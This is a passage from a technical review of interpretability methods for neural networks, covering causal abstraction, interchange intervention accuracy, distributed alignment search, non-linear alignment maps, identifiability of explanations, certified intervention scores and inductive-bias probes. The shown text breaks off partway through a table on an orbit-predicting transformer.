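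Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. Suppose a network implements the odd-even program, but a researcher believes it implements the halves program and aligns U₁ with the unit that holds V₁. Pairing each of the 16 base inputs with each of the 16 source inputs gives 256 possible tests of this unit. The network's output matches the prediction in 128 of them, no better than guessing, even though the network is right on every ordinary input.

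The hypothesis would still fail if we interpreted the two intermediate values differently. The inputs 1100 and 1001 both give V₁ = V₂ = 1, but the parity of the first half is 0 for 1100 and 1 for 1001.

If the source input is always the same as the base input, copying internal states from one to the other changes nothing. As Geiger and colleagues point out, interchange intervention accuracy is then ordinary accuracy.

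### How bisimulation and causal abstraction differ

Bisimulation and causal abstraction both require two systems to stay matched when something changes, but they match different things and cover different changes.

| | Bisimulation | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| What corresponds | Whole states, through a relation | Variables and interventions, through functions |
| Which changes must match | Steps in response to ordinary inputs | Changes to inputs and to chosen internal variables |
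| What must agree | Outputs at every step | Outputs and the algorithm's internal variables, under every intervention covered |
| Constraint on hidden variables | None beyond giving the right outputs now and later | Variables in the alignment must have the right values and effects |

In the earlier network that stores the lamp's state in an idle unit, matching that unit to the lamp's state gives a bisimulation but not a causal abstraction, because overwriting the unit doesn't change the display.

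Causal abstraction implies matching behaviour on every input that ω covers, because setting the inputs is one kind of intervention. The two parity programs show that the converse fails. Researchers usually test causal abstraction on inputs of limited length, whereas a bisimulation covers streams of every length. This limit is practical, since the examples in *Causal Abstraction* include a model of bubble sort with infinitely many variables, which covers lists of any length.

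### Interventions as a richer interface

The comparison suggests that causal faithfulness might be bisimilarity for an observer with more controls. One could extend the ordinary interface with an input for each intervention, such as "set the first intermediate value to 0", and an output that shows the internal variables.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related point about "affordances", the ways a researcher can interact with a model. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings and weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does.

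The proposal can be made exact for deterministic causal models. The network defines a machine whose state is the list of interventions in force. Each new command adds an intervention to the list and overrides any earlier one on the same variable. The machine outputs the value of every variable under those interventions, translated by τ. A second machine, built from the algorithm, receives the same commands but first translates them with ω.

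Each state i of the network's machine can be paired with the state ω(i) of the algorithm's machine. If the causal abstraction equation holds, paired states have the same output. If translating commands one at a time also gives the same result as translating the whole list, a new command leads from one pair to another, so the pairing is a bisimulation. Conversely, if the two starting states are bisimilar, the machines' outputs agree after every list of commands, as the equation requires.

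This explains how two programs can be equivalent in one sense but not another. The parity programs are bisimilar through the ordinary interface but not through the richer one, where the input 0100 followed by "set the first intermediate value to 0" gives 0 in the halves program and 1 in the odd-even program.

However, someone has to choose which variables the interface exposes. If it exposed every activation under its own name, networks of different sizes could never match, and no network would match the lamp. If it exposed none, the comparison would cover only ordinary behaviour.

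Choosing different operations can even reverse the verdict. In the odd-even program, let the command "set the parity of the first half to c" replace the rule for V₁ with

V₁ = c ⊕ X₂ ⊕ X₃.

V₂ is still X₂ ⊕ X₄, so the output becomes c ⊕ X₃ ⊕ X₄, the same as the halves program's output when U₁ is c. A similar command for V₂ imitates setting U₂. If the interface has these two commands and displays V₁ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ X₃ and V₂ ⊕ X₂ ⊕ X₃ as the parities of the two halves, the odd-even program becomes bisimilar to the halves program.

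One can object that these commands perform part of the computation themselves, since the new rule uses X₂ to calculate V₁ and the program never does. This is a good reason to prefer plain overwriting, but it doesn't follow from the definition of bisimilarity.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a similar pair of circuits. Both take two pairs of objects and compute whether the pairs are both matching or both non-matching. One circuit checks each pair and compares the results. The other checks the first pair and separately calculates the final answer from all four objects. A reversible recoding turns the second circuit's variables into the first's, since the final answer and the result for the first pair together determine the result for the second pair. But an experimenter has to replace the rules for two variables at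 once in the second circuit to imitate setting the first pair's result in the first circuit.

Under one proposal, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after some recoding from an allowed class. The class might contain only linear recodings, for example, or all reversible ones. If any recoding is allowed, the requirement becomes nearly trivial, as a theorem discussed in the next section shows.

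Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even this permissive definition of implementation, because the recoding still lets an experimenter control the system. But they deny that every such implementation explains much. A useful explanation should also predict what the system does in new situations. For example, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking each pair separately, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. Predictive success gives a practical reason to prefer some variables to others, but which ones predict best is an empirical question.

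### Distributed alignment search

In neural networks, a variable is often spread across several units, and each unit may carry parts of several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that decides whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its two hidden units are

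h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. This is right for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher aligns x₁ with h₁ and copies h₁ from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1). The algorithm predicts "true", because x₁ is now 1 and x₂ was already 1. But h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ stays at 0.94, so the sum is only 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

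The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the activations back, the two coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Replacing the first coordinate and then restoring the rotation gives 0.60 and 1.28. These sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The earlier attempt failed because the researcher looked at individual units.

Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

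1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network and the number of dimensions to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the layer's activations, h_base and h_source.
3. Multiply both by a rotation matrix R.
4. Replace the base's coordinates for one variable with the source's coordinates.
5. Reverse the rotation and let the network finish the base run with the new activations.
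6. Make the same replacement in the algorithm to find the output it predicts.
7. Adjust R by gradient descent to make the network more likely to give that output, keeping the network's own weights fixed.
8. After repeating this for many pairs, measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

Steps 3 to 5 produce the activations

h_new = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give this formula for any invertible linear map, of which a rotation is one example.

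The 2023 paper tested the method on a network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way. The search found separate directions for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. These directions could not be broken down into representations of the individual objects.

A second test used a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another when they differ by one word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The search again reached 100%, for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But further analysis showed that the part of the activations it had found stored the identities of the two words, and copying both words also copies the relation between them. A location can therefore score perfectly because it contains enough information to determine a variable, even if the network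 hasn't calculated that variable yet.

The original method requires researchers to choose the number of dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces boundless distributed alignment search, which learns this number along with the rotation, and applies it to the language model Alpaca.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies the method as "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for it in the network. A low score is therefore hard to interpret. The algorithm may be wrong, the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or the network may store the variable in a form that no rotation can isolate.

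A high score can also be misleading, because the replacement may produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with activations that fill a disc of radius r. If one point lies at the right edge and another at the top, combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives a point outside the disc, at distance 1.41r from the centre. All three common intervention methods they tested, including Boundless distributed alignment search, shifted activations away from their ordinary distribution.

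Such a shift is harmless for many purposes if the rest of the network ignores it. But it can activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. If that pathway gives the predicted output, the test appears to confirm an algorithm that the network does not normally carry out. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the search, which reduced the shift in a language model with seven billion parameters without reducing accuracy.

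### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

Joshi and colleagues use computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causation to argue that different claims about a network's internals need different kinds of evidence. Their main example is a language model that refuses some harmful requests.

An associational claim might be that certain activations predict whether the model refuses. An interventional claim might be that changing those activations changes how often it refuses. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that the model would have refused a prompt it complied with if its activations had been changed in a particular way. Evidence for one of these kinds of claim is not enough to establish the kinds listed after it.

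Probing provides evidence of association, because the researcher observes the network without changing it. Ablation, which removes a component or replaces its activations with zeros or averages, provides interventional evidence, as do activation patching and distributed alignment search.

| Method | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | The probe can read the variable from the activations | Whether the network uses it |
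| Ablation | The output depends on the component under this replacement | How the component affects the output in normal use |
| Activation patching | Copying this value changes the output on the tested inputs | Whether other components could have the same effect |
| Distributed alignment search | The algorithm predicts the effects of the tested replacements | Whether another algorithm or location would do as well |

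In the Othello experiments described earlier, the probes provided evidence of association and the board edits provided evidence of intervention.

A successful intervention on a component doesn't show that the component is necessary. Suppose a network keeps two copies of the lamp's state and displays "on" if either copy is on. When the lamp is off, switching one copy to on changes the display, so a single copy is sufficient to turn the display on. When the lamp is on, switching one copy to off has no effect because the other is still on, so the switched copy isn't necessary to keep the display on. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing patching in both directions.

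They also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This doesn't show that half the findings are wrong, because the result depends on how one reads common verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may not intend as causal.

Their distinction between intervention and counterfactual evidence is less clear for neural networks. They argue that ordinary patching can't establish a counterfactual claim, because that requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. But a deterministic network is itself such a model, so a researcher can rerun the same prompt, change one activation and see exactly what the network would have output. If the output is sampled at random, the rerun must also use the same random numbers, just as the copies of the coin worlds shared their tosses.

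The difficulty returns when the claim is about a concept. The question "Would the model have refused if it had represented this request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies a change to the activations that alters that representation and nothing else. Patching can measure the effect of any proposed change, but whether the change corresponds to the concept depends on the alignment map.

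## Do intervention tests single out one internal structure?

Intervention tests usually don't single out one internal structure. Even in networks small enough to search completely, many explanations pass the same tests. If the alignment map can be any function, almost any algorithm for a task can pass on almost any network that performs that task. Requiring simpler maps and testing on new kinds of input rule out many of these matches, but nobody has shown that they leave only one.

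Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

### Every explanation of a very small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* describes exhaustive searches for explanations of networks that compute simple logical functions. The main example is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The lamp's state after two tokens is also their XOR, with 1 for "press" and 0 for "wait". The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each until it computed XOR perfectly. They then listed explanations of the network in two ways.

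One approach starts with circuits, which are parts of the network that contain at least one path from an input to an output. The researchers ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then interpreted each circuit as an arrangement of logic gates. Working layer by layer, they looked for cut-off values that would turn a unit's activations into 0s and 1s, and recorded every gate that fitted. For example, a unit fits the gate "not both" if its activation is above the cut-off except when both inputs are 1. When several gates fitted, they continued the search with each one. The circuits had 535.8 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

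The other way starts from an algorithm. The researchers tried matching the intermediate steps of two XOR formulas to every possible set of units and measured interchange intervention accuracy for each match. They found 159 perfect matches, not counting any contained in a larger perfect match. Both formulas had perfect matches in more than one place, so the tests identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

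### How different are these explanations?

The interpretations vary less than their totals suggest. In another XOR network, the 24 interpretations of one circuit use only six sets of cut-offs. The four interpretations that share each set differ only in how some gates would respond to combinations of values that never occur.

For example, let P be 1 if the two inputs match, and let Q be 1 unless both inputs are 1. The final gate computes "not P" in one interpretation and "Q and not P" in another. These disagree only when P and Q are both 0, which is impossible on ordinary inputs because the inputs would have to differ and also both be 1. The search counts the two interpretations separately because it checks gates only on ordinary inputs. An experimenter could set both units to their 0 values and see which interpretation predicts the output.

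Other differences arise because the search allows only variables with two values. In the same circuit, one unit's activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. The unit detects "neither" if the cut-off is high and "not both" if it is low. A variable with three values, the number of inputs that are 1, would cover both interpretations.

The algorithm-first approach also gives more than one answer for this network. The researchers tested all 56 formulas for XOR up to a certain size, and four matched the network perfectly, with 12 perfect matches between them. One formula computes "at least one, and not both". Another computes "neither 'both' nor 'none'", using the same units with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed. The other two repeat the check for whether either input is 1. One could reasonably call all four the same strategy, but its location is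 still ambiguous because two different units can serve as the detector for "at least one".

The counts show that passing the standard tests is not enough to choose one explanation unless researchers also decide which differences matter, even though the network doesn't have tens of thousands of different mechanisms.

### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the searches on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found no explanation. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

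Training a network on several tasks had the opposite effect. With three units per hidden layer, the number of explanations fell as the number of logic gates the network had to compute at once rose from one to four, but didn't change significantly between four and six. The number probably fell because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

Language models are far larger than these networks but also perform far more tasks, so the two trends point in opposite directions. Toy networks also allow only a few tests. XOR has four possible inputs, so each variable can be tested on only 16 pairs of base and source inputs. A language task offers millions of pairs, which give a wrong explanation many more chances to fail.

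An exhaustive search of a large network isn't feasible, but the researchers searched part of a network larger than the XOR ones. They trained a network with two layers of 128 units, followed by much narrower layers, to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. The narrow part alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly. Any working circuit in the wide part could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit of this kind or at least 3,209. This shows that ambiguity can remain in a network trained on more complex data, although the part they searched was about as small as the XOR networks.

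### With an unrestricted map, every algorithm fits

The XOR searches matched variables to units by simple cut-offs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study what happens when the alignment map can transform each layer's activations in any reversible way. The interventions work as in distributed alignment search, with this map in place of the rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that, for some map of this kind, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

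1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are: one could arrange them in a list, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer. Mathematicians call such a function injective.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation pattern would make the network give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each of the algorithm's variables can have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
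5. The network performs the task correctly on every ordinary input.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, including runs that themselves involved interventions.

To see why injective activations matter, suppose a network reads four lamp tokens and outputs 1 if the lamp ends up on. Its middle layer has three units, and all 16 inputs give different activations there. If we number each input by its binary value, so that 1000 is 8 and 0100 is 4, an alignment map can turn the activations for input j into the code (j, j, j). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so one can calculate every variable of every algorithm from it.

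The halves program from the previous section compares the parity of the first two tokens with that of the last two. We assign the first coordinate to the first parity and the second coordinate to the second, and leave the third unassigned. Replacing the first coordinate of the base input 1000 with that of the source input 0100 gives the code (4, 8, 8). No ordinary input has this code, so we can choose which activation pattern it stands for. The halves program outputs 1 after this replacement, so we choose an unused pattern for which the network outputs 1.

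Only 16 of the 16³ = 4,096 possible codes belong to ordinary inputs. Treating the other 4,080 the same way gives the halves program a perfect score, however the network works. The odd-even program, which pairs token 1 with token 3 and token 2 with token 4, outputs 0 after the same replacement. If we instead choose a pattern for which the network outputs 0, and adjust the other codes accordingly, the odd-even program also gets a perfect score.

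The general proof extends this idea to infinitely many inputs. There are more real numbers than items in any list, so every coordinate can give each activation pattern on the list its own value. For each answer, there are more suitable activation patterns than the interventions can use up. The resulting map is like the history table from the first section, because it looks up the algorithm's answer for each intervention.

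The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. They also tested 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. The third assumption can fail in language models, since some tokens may never be the most likely next token, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. But the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

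### Perfect scores on untrained networks

In experiments, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest assigns variables to individual units. The second is linear and can also rotate the activations. The third is a reversible neural network, which can transform the activations non-linearly.

The first experiment used the task of deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike in the same way, on which the original distributed alignment search had scored 100%. With a linear map, the score for the algorithm that checks each pair separately dropped substantially in the network's third layer, which could suggest where the network stores the two results. With a non-linear map, scores were close to perfect in every layer, so they no longer suggested a location. The most complex maps scored over 80% on networks with random weights, which can't do the task.

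One algorithm, which copies the first object and does everything else in a single step, scored near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists for this algorithm too, if the network meets the theorem's assumptions. A non-linear map trained on only 1,000 interventions scored over 99% on them, but with 1,280,000 it scored no more than 55% even on its training interventions. The map was probably too small to memorise that many answers, so a low score may reflect the map's size rather than the network's mechanism.

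The second task was to complete sentences with the right name, as in the earlier example of John giving Mary a drink. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second of the two names appears again as the giver. The algorithm then outputs the other name. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task.

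Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size tested. The largest model was also tracked through training, and it began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | Accuracy with random weights | Accuracy as training proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near perfect | Near perfect throughout |
| Non-linear, four layers | Near perfect | Dips at step 1,000, then recovers |
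| Non-linear, one or two layers | Lower | Eventually perfect |
| Linear | Lower | Rises with the model's own accuracy, to nearly perfect |

The score for the eight-layer map doesn't show whether the model has learned the task. The linear score is more informative because it tracks the model's progress. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. They also note that the linear score was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may itself learn part of the task.

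### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can build an algorithm into a network and check whether the intervention score detects it. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task about three pairs of objects, where the answer is "true" if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third pairs both match.

Algorithm A computes these two conditions separately and checks whether either holds. Algorithm B computes whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, and checks whether both are true. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained some networks to respond to interventions as algorithm A would, and others to respond as algorithm B would. They then scored both algorithms on each network, at the layer where they had built in the variables.

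| Built-in algorithm | Map | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Linear | About 100% | About 75% |
| A | Non-linear | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| B | Linear | About 65% | About 100% |
| B | Non-linear | About 100% | About 100% |

Only the linear maps picked out the right algorithm. This is good evidence against relying on a high score from a powerful map, but weaker evidence for relying on linear maps. The training had placed each variable in its own group of units, which guaranteed that a linear map could find it. This may not be true of a network whose training doesn't impose this arrangement.

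A map that changed nothing would score 50% here, since half the interventions should leave the answer unchanged. A researcher who had thought only of algorithm B, the wrong one, might see a score of 75% and conclude that the network partly implements it.

### Which maps should count?

Philosophers faced a similar problem with computers. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable, the claim that an object runs a program becomes trivial. Many philosophers hoped to avoid this by requiring the mapping to preserve causes and effects as well as sequences of states. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe the new theorem as an even stronger triviality argument because it applies to causal mappings too.

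They see some value in the theorem because its proof shows how to control a network through the variables of any suitable algorithm. But they also want explanations to predict what a network will do in new situations, including after more training, and a map made to fit known cases helps little with that.

One could limit the map's complexity, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Researchers who use probes have the same problem and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never solved it. Some of these researchers report accuracy at several levels of complexity instead of choosing one, which would also be useful for alignment maps. In the Pythia experiment, the complexity needed for a perfect score fell during training, and this trend is more informative than the perfect score alone.

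The most common restriction is to linear maps. One argument for it is that later parts of a network can easily use linearly readable information. Geiger and colleagues also report that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, but this evidence is weakened because most of the searches they cite assumed linear maps.

Linear maps are not always adequate. Geiger and colleagues describe a study in which small recurrent networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols by adding together one vector for each symbol. Each vector's direction encoded the symbol, and its order of magnitude encoded the symbol's position. If a symbol appeared twice, both copies lay along the same line, so no rotation could separate them. Whether linear maps are adequate is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between networks and variables.

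Even if linear maps are adequate, more than one explanation may pass the test. The XOR searches used individual units and cut-offs, which is simpler than allowing rotations, and still found several perfect matches. Without limits on the map, every explanation would pass, but limiting it doesn't ensure that only one does.

### Random networks and new inputs

As with probes, researchers can use an untrained copy of the network as a control. On the largest Pythia model, the eight-layer map fails this control because it scores just as well on the untrained copy, while the linear map passes. But passing it doesn't show which algorithm the trained network uses, because several algorithms could score higher on the trained network than on the untrained copy.

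Testing the map on new inputs is more demanding if they are new in a relevant way. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but contained names that had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. On the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear map scored fairly well. So this test distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without requiring a linear map.

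Testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't always expose a false explanation. In the experiment with three pairs, the test objects were new random vectors, yet the wrong algorithm still scored near-perfectly with the non-linear maps. A better test would use inputs for which a false explanation is likely to make a wrong prediction.

Jing Huang and others, cited by Geiger and colleagues, used only linear maps to locate variables in language models, then used those variables to predict whether the models would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. If the model represents the comparison in the same way, it should still answer correctly. This is evidence that the variables are useful for prediction, though another set of variables might predict just as well.

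### Is one explanation necessary?

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make the same predictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* uses this example to ask whether interpretability needs a unique explanation. Several explanations may work equally well for someone who only wants to predict or control a network.

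This is reasonable when the explanations agree about every situation that matters. Either the halves program or the odd-even program is enough to predict the lamp, but an engineer who plans to change the first intermediate value needs to know which one the network implements.

A further experiment may distinguish two explanations that agree on every intervention tested so far. If they agree on every intervention that anyone could perform, no experiment can distinguish them, and a preference for one must rest on something else, such as simplicity. In the XOR networks, however, choosing the circuit with the fewest parts still left more than one explanation. The researchers also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different algorithm.

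### Certifying a score

We have not yet accounted for error in the intervention scores. Researchers can test only a sample of interventions, and they often look at the results before deciding whether to continue. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how to put reliable error margins on such scores.

The first step is to state what the score is an average of. Let D be a distribution over inputs, Π a distribution over interventions, and Y(X, I) the score, between 0 and 1, for intervention I on input X. The quantity to estimate is the average

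θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

For interchange intervention accuracy, Y is 1 if the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction and 0 if it doesn't. If a researcher fixes the number of independent tests n in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ the observed average is within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

of θ. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. A margin of one point takes 18,445 tests.

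This guarantee fails if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, whose margins hold simultaneously for every number of tests. The simplest version has a margin of 9.5 points after 1,000 tests. A more efficient version accounts for how much the scores vary, and in the paper's experiments it reduced the number of tests needed for certification by a factor of 10 to 30.

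Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions where an algorithm's predictions seem likely to fail. Suppose the predictions fail on 1% of interventions drawn from Π. If a researcher draws half the tests from the known failures and half from Π, about 50.5% of the tests will fail. To recover the average under Π, Asiaee weights each result by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the new sampling scheme. Each failure then counts for about 0.02 and each success for 2, so the expected failure rate is again 1%.

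Asiaee applied these methods to simplified versions of networks that recognise handwritten digits, and to GPT-2 circuits that complete a sentence with the right name. Some scores were high enough to certify, but some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The results also depended on the choice of interventions. For example, replacing each internal variable with probability 0.1 is a milder test than replacing each with probability 0.5, so the two give different averages.

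A certificate shows that the average score is accurate for the chosen inputs and interventions, but not that the network has the proposed structure. An explanation with a certified score of 99% could still fail every time on a particular 1% of cases.

The untrained Pythia model, which has learned nothing about the task, is a clearer example. With enough tests, a researcher could correctly certify both a near-perfect score for the non-linear map on sentences with familiar names and a low score on sentences with new names. More tests with familiar names would only make the researcher more certain of the high score.

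## Which interpretability claims need more than behavioural equivalence?

Behavioural equivalence can establish a claim about a system only if the claim holds for every system with the same behaviour. Many claims about neural networks don't meet this condition. The table sorts six kinds of claim by the evidence they need, with an example of each from the lamp.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed | Is exact bisimilarity enough? |
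|---|---|---|---|
| One system can replace another | The press counter can run the lamp's display | Agreement on everything that users can send and see | Yes, within the interface |
| The system will give certain outputs | The display will show "off" after two presses | Agreement with a system whose outputs we can calculate | Yes, within the interface |
| The system represents a variable | One unit holds the lamp's state | A simple reading that works on new inputs and beats suitable controls | No |
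| The system uses the variable | The display depends on that unit | Interventions on the unit | No |
| An edit will have a certain effect | Setting the unit to "on" lights the display until the next press | Tests of that kind of edit, including on new inputs | No |
| The system will behave in a certain way after further training | A buzzer trained on two examples will follow the lamp on other streams too | Training experiments | No |

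### What behaviour can establish

Suppose a controller chooses each token it sends to the lamp after seeing the earlier displays, and an engineer replaces the two-state machine with the press counter. The first display is the same, so the controller sends the same first token. Bisimilarity guarantees that the next display is the same too, and so on forever. The argument also covers a controller that chooses at random, because it applies to each possible outcome of the random choices. The swap is therefore safe, and anyone can predict the counter's display by running the two-state machine.

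This guarantee covers only what the interface includes. If the controller times out after a millisecond, response time is part of the interface, and a slower machine is not equivalent. For customers who fine-tune a language model (train it further on their own data), the way the model responds to training is also part of the interface.

The other claims in the table can be true of one system and false of another that is bisimilar to it. For example, a linear function can read the lamp's state from the two-state machine, which stores it directly, but not from the history table, which stores only the tokens. If we allowed any function, not just linear ones, the claim that the lamp's state can be read from a system would add nothing to the behavioural claim, as we saw earlier.

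Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use an analogy to explain why a system doesn't necessarily represent the information that can be read from it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a powerful enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word in any meaningful sense. Similarly, the idle unit carries information that its network doesn't use. The halves and odd-even programs give the same outputs until someone edits an intermediate value.

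Bisimilarity can establish more when combined with facts about a system's internals. If a box is bisimilar to the lamp and has exactly two states, both reachable, it must be the two-state machine with its states renamed. The box's state then represents the lamp's, and switching the box's state changes the display. Nobody has a comparably tight limit on the number of states in a language model.

Errors in behaviour don't always refute a claim about a model's internals. Millière and Buckner point out that psychologists often blame human errors on limits of memory or attention rather than a lack of competence, and some errors by language models might have a similar explanation. Such an explanation needs independent evidence, because otherwise it could be used to excuse any failure. In the taxi experiments, Beckmann and colleagues supplied such evidence by reading the correct intersection from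 the network's activations.

### Equal before training, different after it

Suppose two networks run the lamp's display perfectly. Network A's last hidden layer holds s, which is 1 if the lamp is on and 0 if it is off. Network B's last hidden layer holds n, the number of presses, and its output rule shows "on" when n is odd. The two networks are bisimilar.

An engineer now adds a buzzer that should sound when the lamp is on. The engineer trains a new linear output on each network using two examples, in which the signal is 1 after one press and 0 after two. Network A learns the rule "signal = s", and network B learns "signal = 2 − n". After three presses the lamp is on, and network A gives the correct signal of 1, while network B gives −1.

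Gradient descent produces such differences because it works on a network's weights, and behaviour doesn't determine the weights. Let f(x) be a network's output for input x. A small training step on an example x′ changes f(x) by approximately

−η K(x, x′) g, where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

Here η is the step size, g is the rate at which the error on x′ changes with the output for x′, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. K measures how strongly training on one input affects the output for another. For the buzzer, K is ss′ + 1 in network A and nn′ + 1 in network B. In network A, the one-press example therefore has twice as much influence on the signal after three presses as the two-press example (K = 2 against 1). In network B, the two-press example has more influence (K = 7 against 4).

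One could add commands such as "train on this dataset" to the interface, just as interventions became inputs in an earlier section. Two networks that are bisimilar through this interface would also behave the same after further training. Checking this exactly would require testing every possible dataset, so researchers can only test a sample.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Keyon Vafa and others, introduces a way to do this called an inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to choose some functions over others when the data fit several. If a network has learned a world's states, it should favour functions that depend only on those states. For a world with finitely many states, the probe works as follows:

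1. Give every state of the world a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on a small sample of inputs with their labels.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Start again from the original network with new labels, and repeat many times.

Let φ(x) be the world's state after input x, and let m_D be the function that the network computes after fine-tuning on dataset D. The probe has two scores:

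respecting state = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′) )

distinguishing state = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ).

Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Network B fails to respect the lamp's state, because its buzzer signal after one press differs from its signal after three, even though the lamp is in the same state both times. A network that always made the same prediction would respect state perfectly but would never distinguish states. The probe doesn't measure accuracy, because a small dataset doesn't determine the labels of unseen states.

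### A transformer trained on orbits

The paper's main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with laws of motion and gravity that also apply to other problems. The researchers asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned such laws.

A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position in a series of planetary positions, after training on 10 million simulated solar systems with up to ten planets each. Its predictions were almost perfect on new solar systems, with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

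Under Newton's laws, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine what happens next, so they make up the world's state. The researchers created 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of this state, and fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on each dataset. They compared each copy's predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states, and different predictions for similar ones.

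They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law gives the size of this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In one test, they gave the transformer the true force at 1% of the points on orbits from our own solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in about 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples.

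| Sample | Formula that best described the predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
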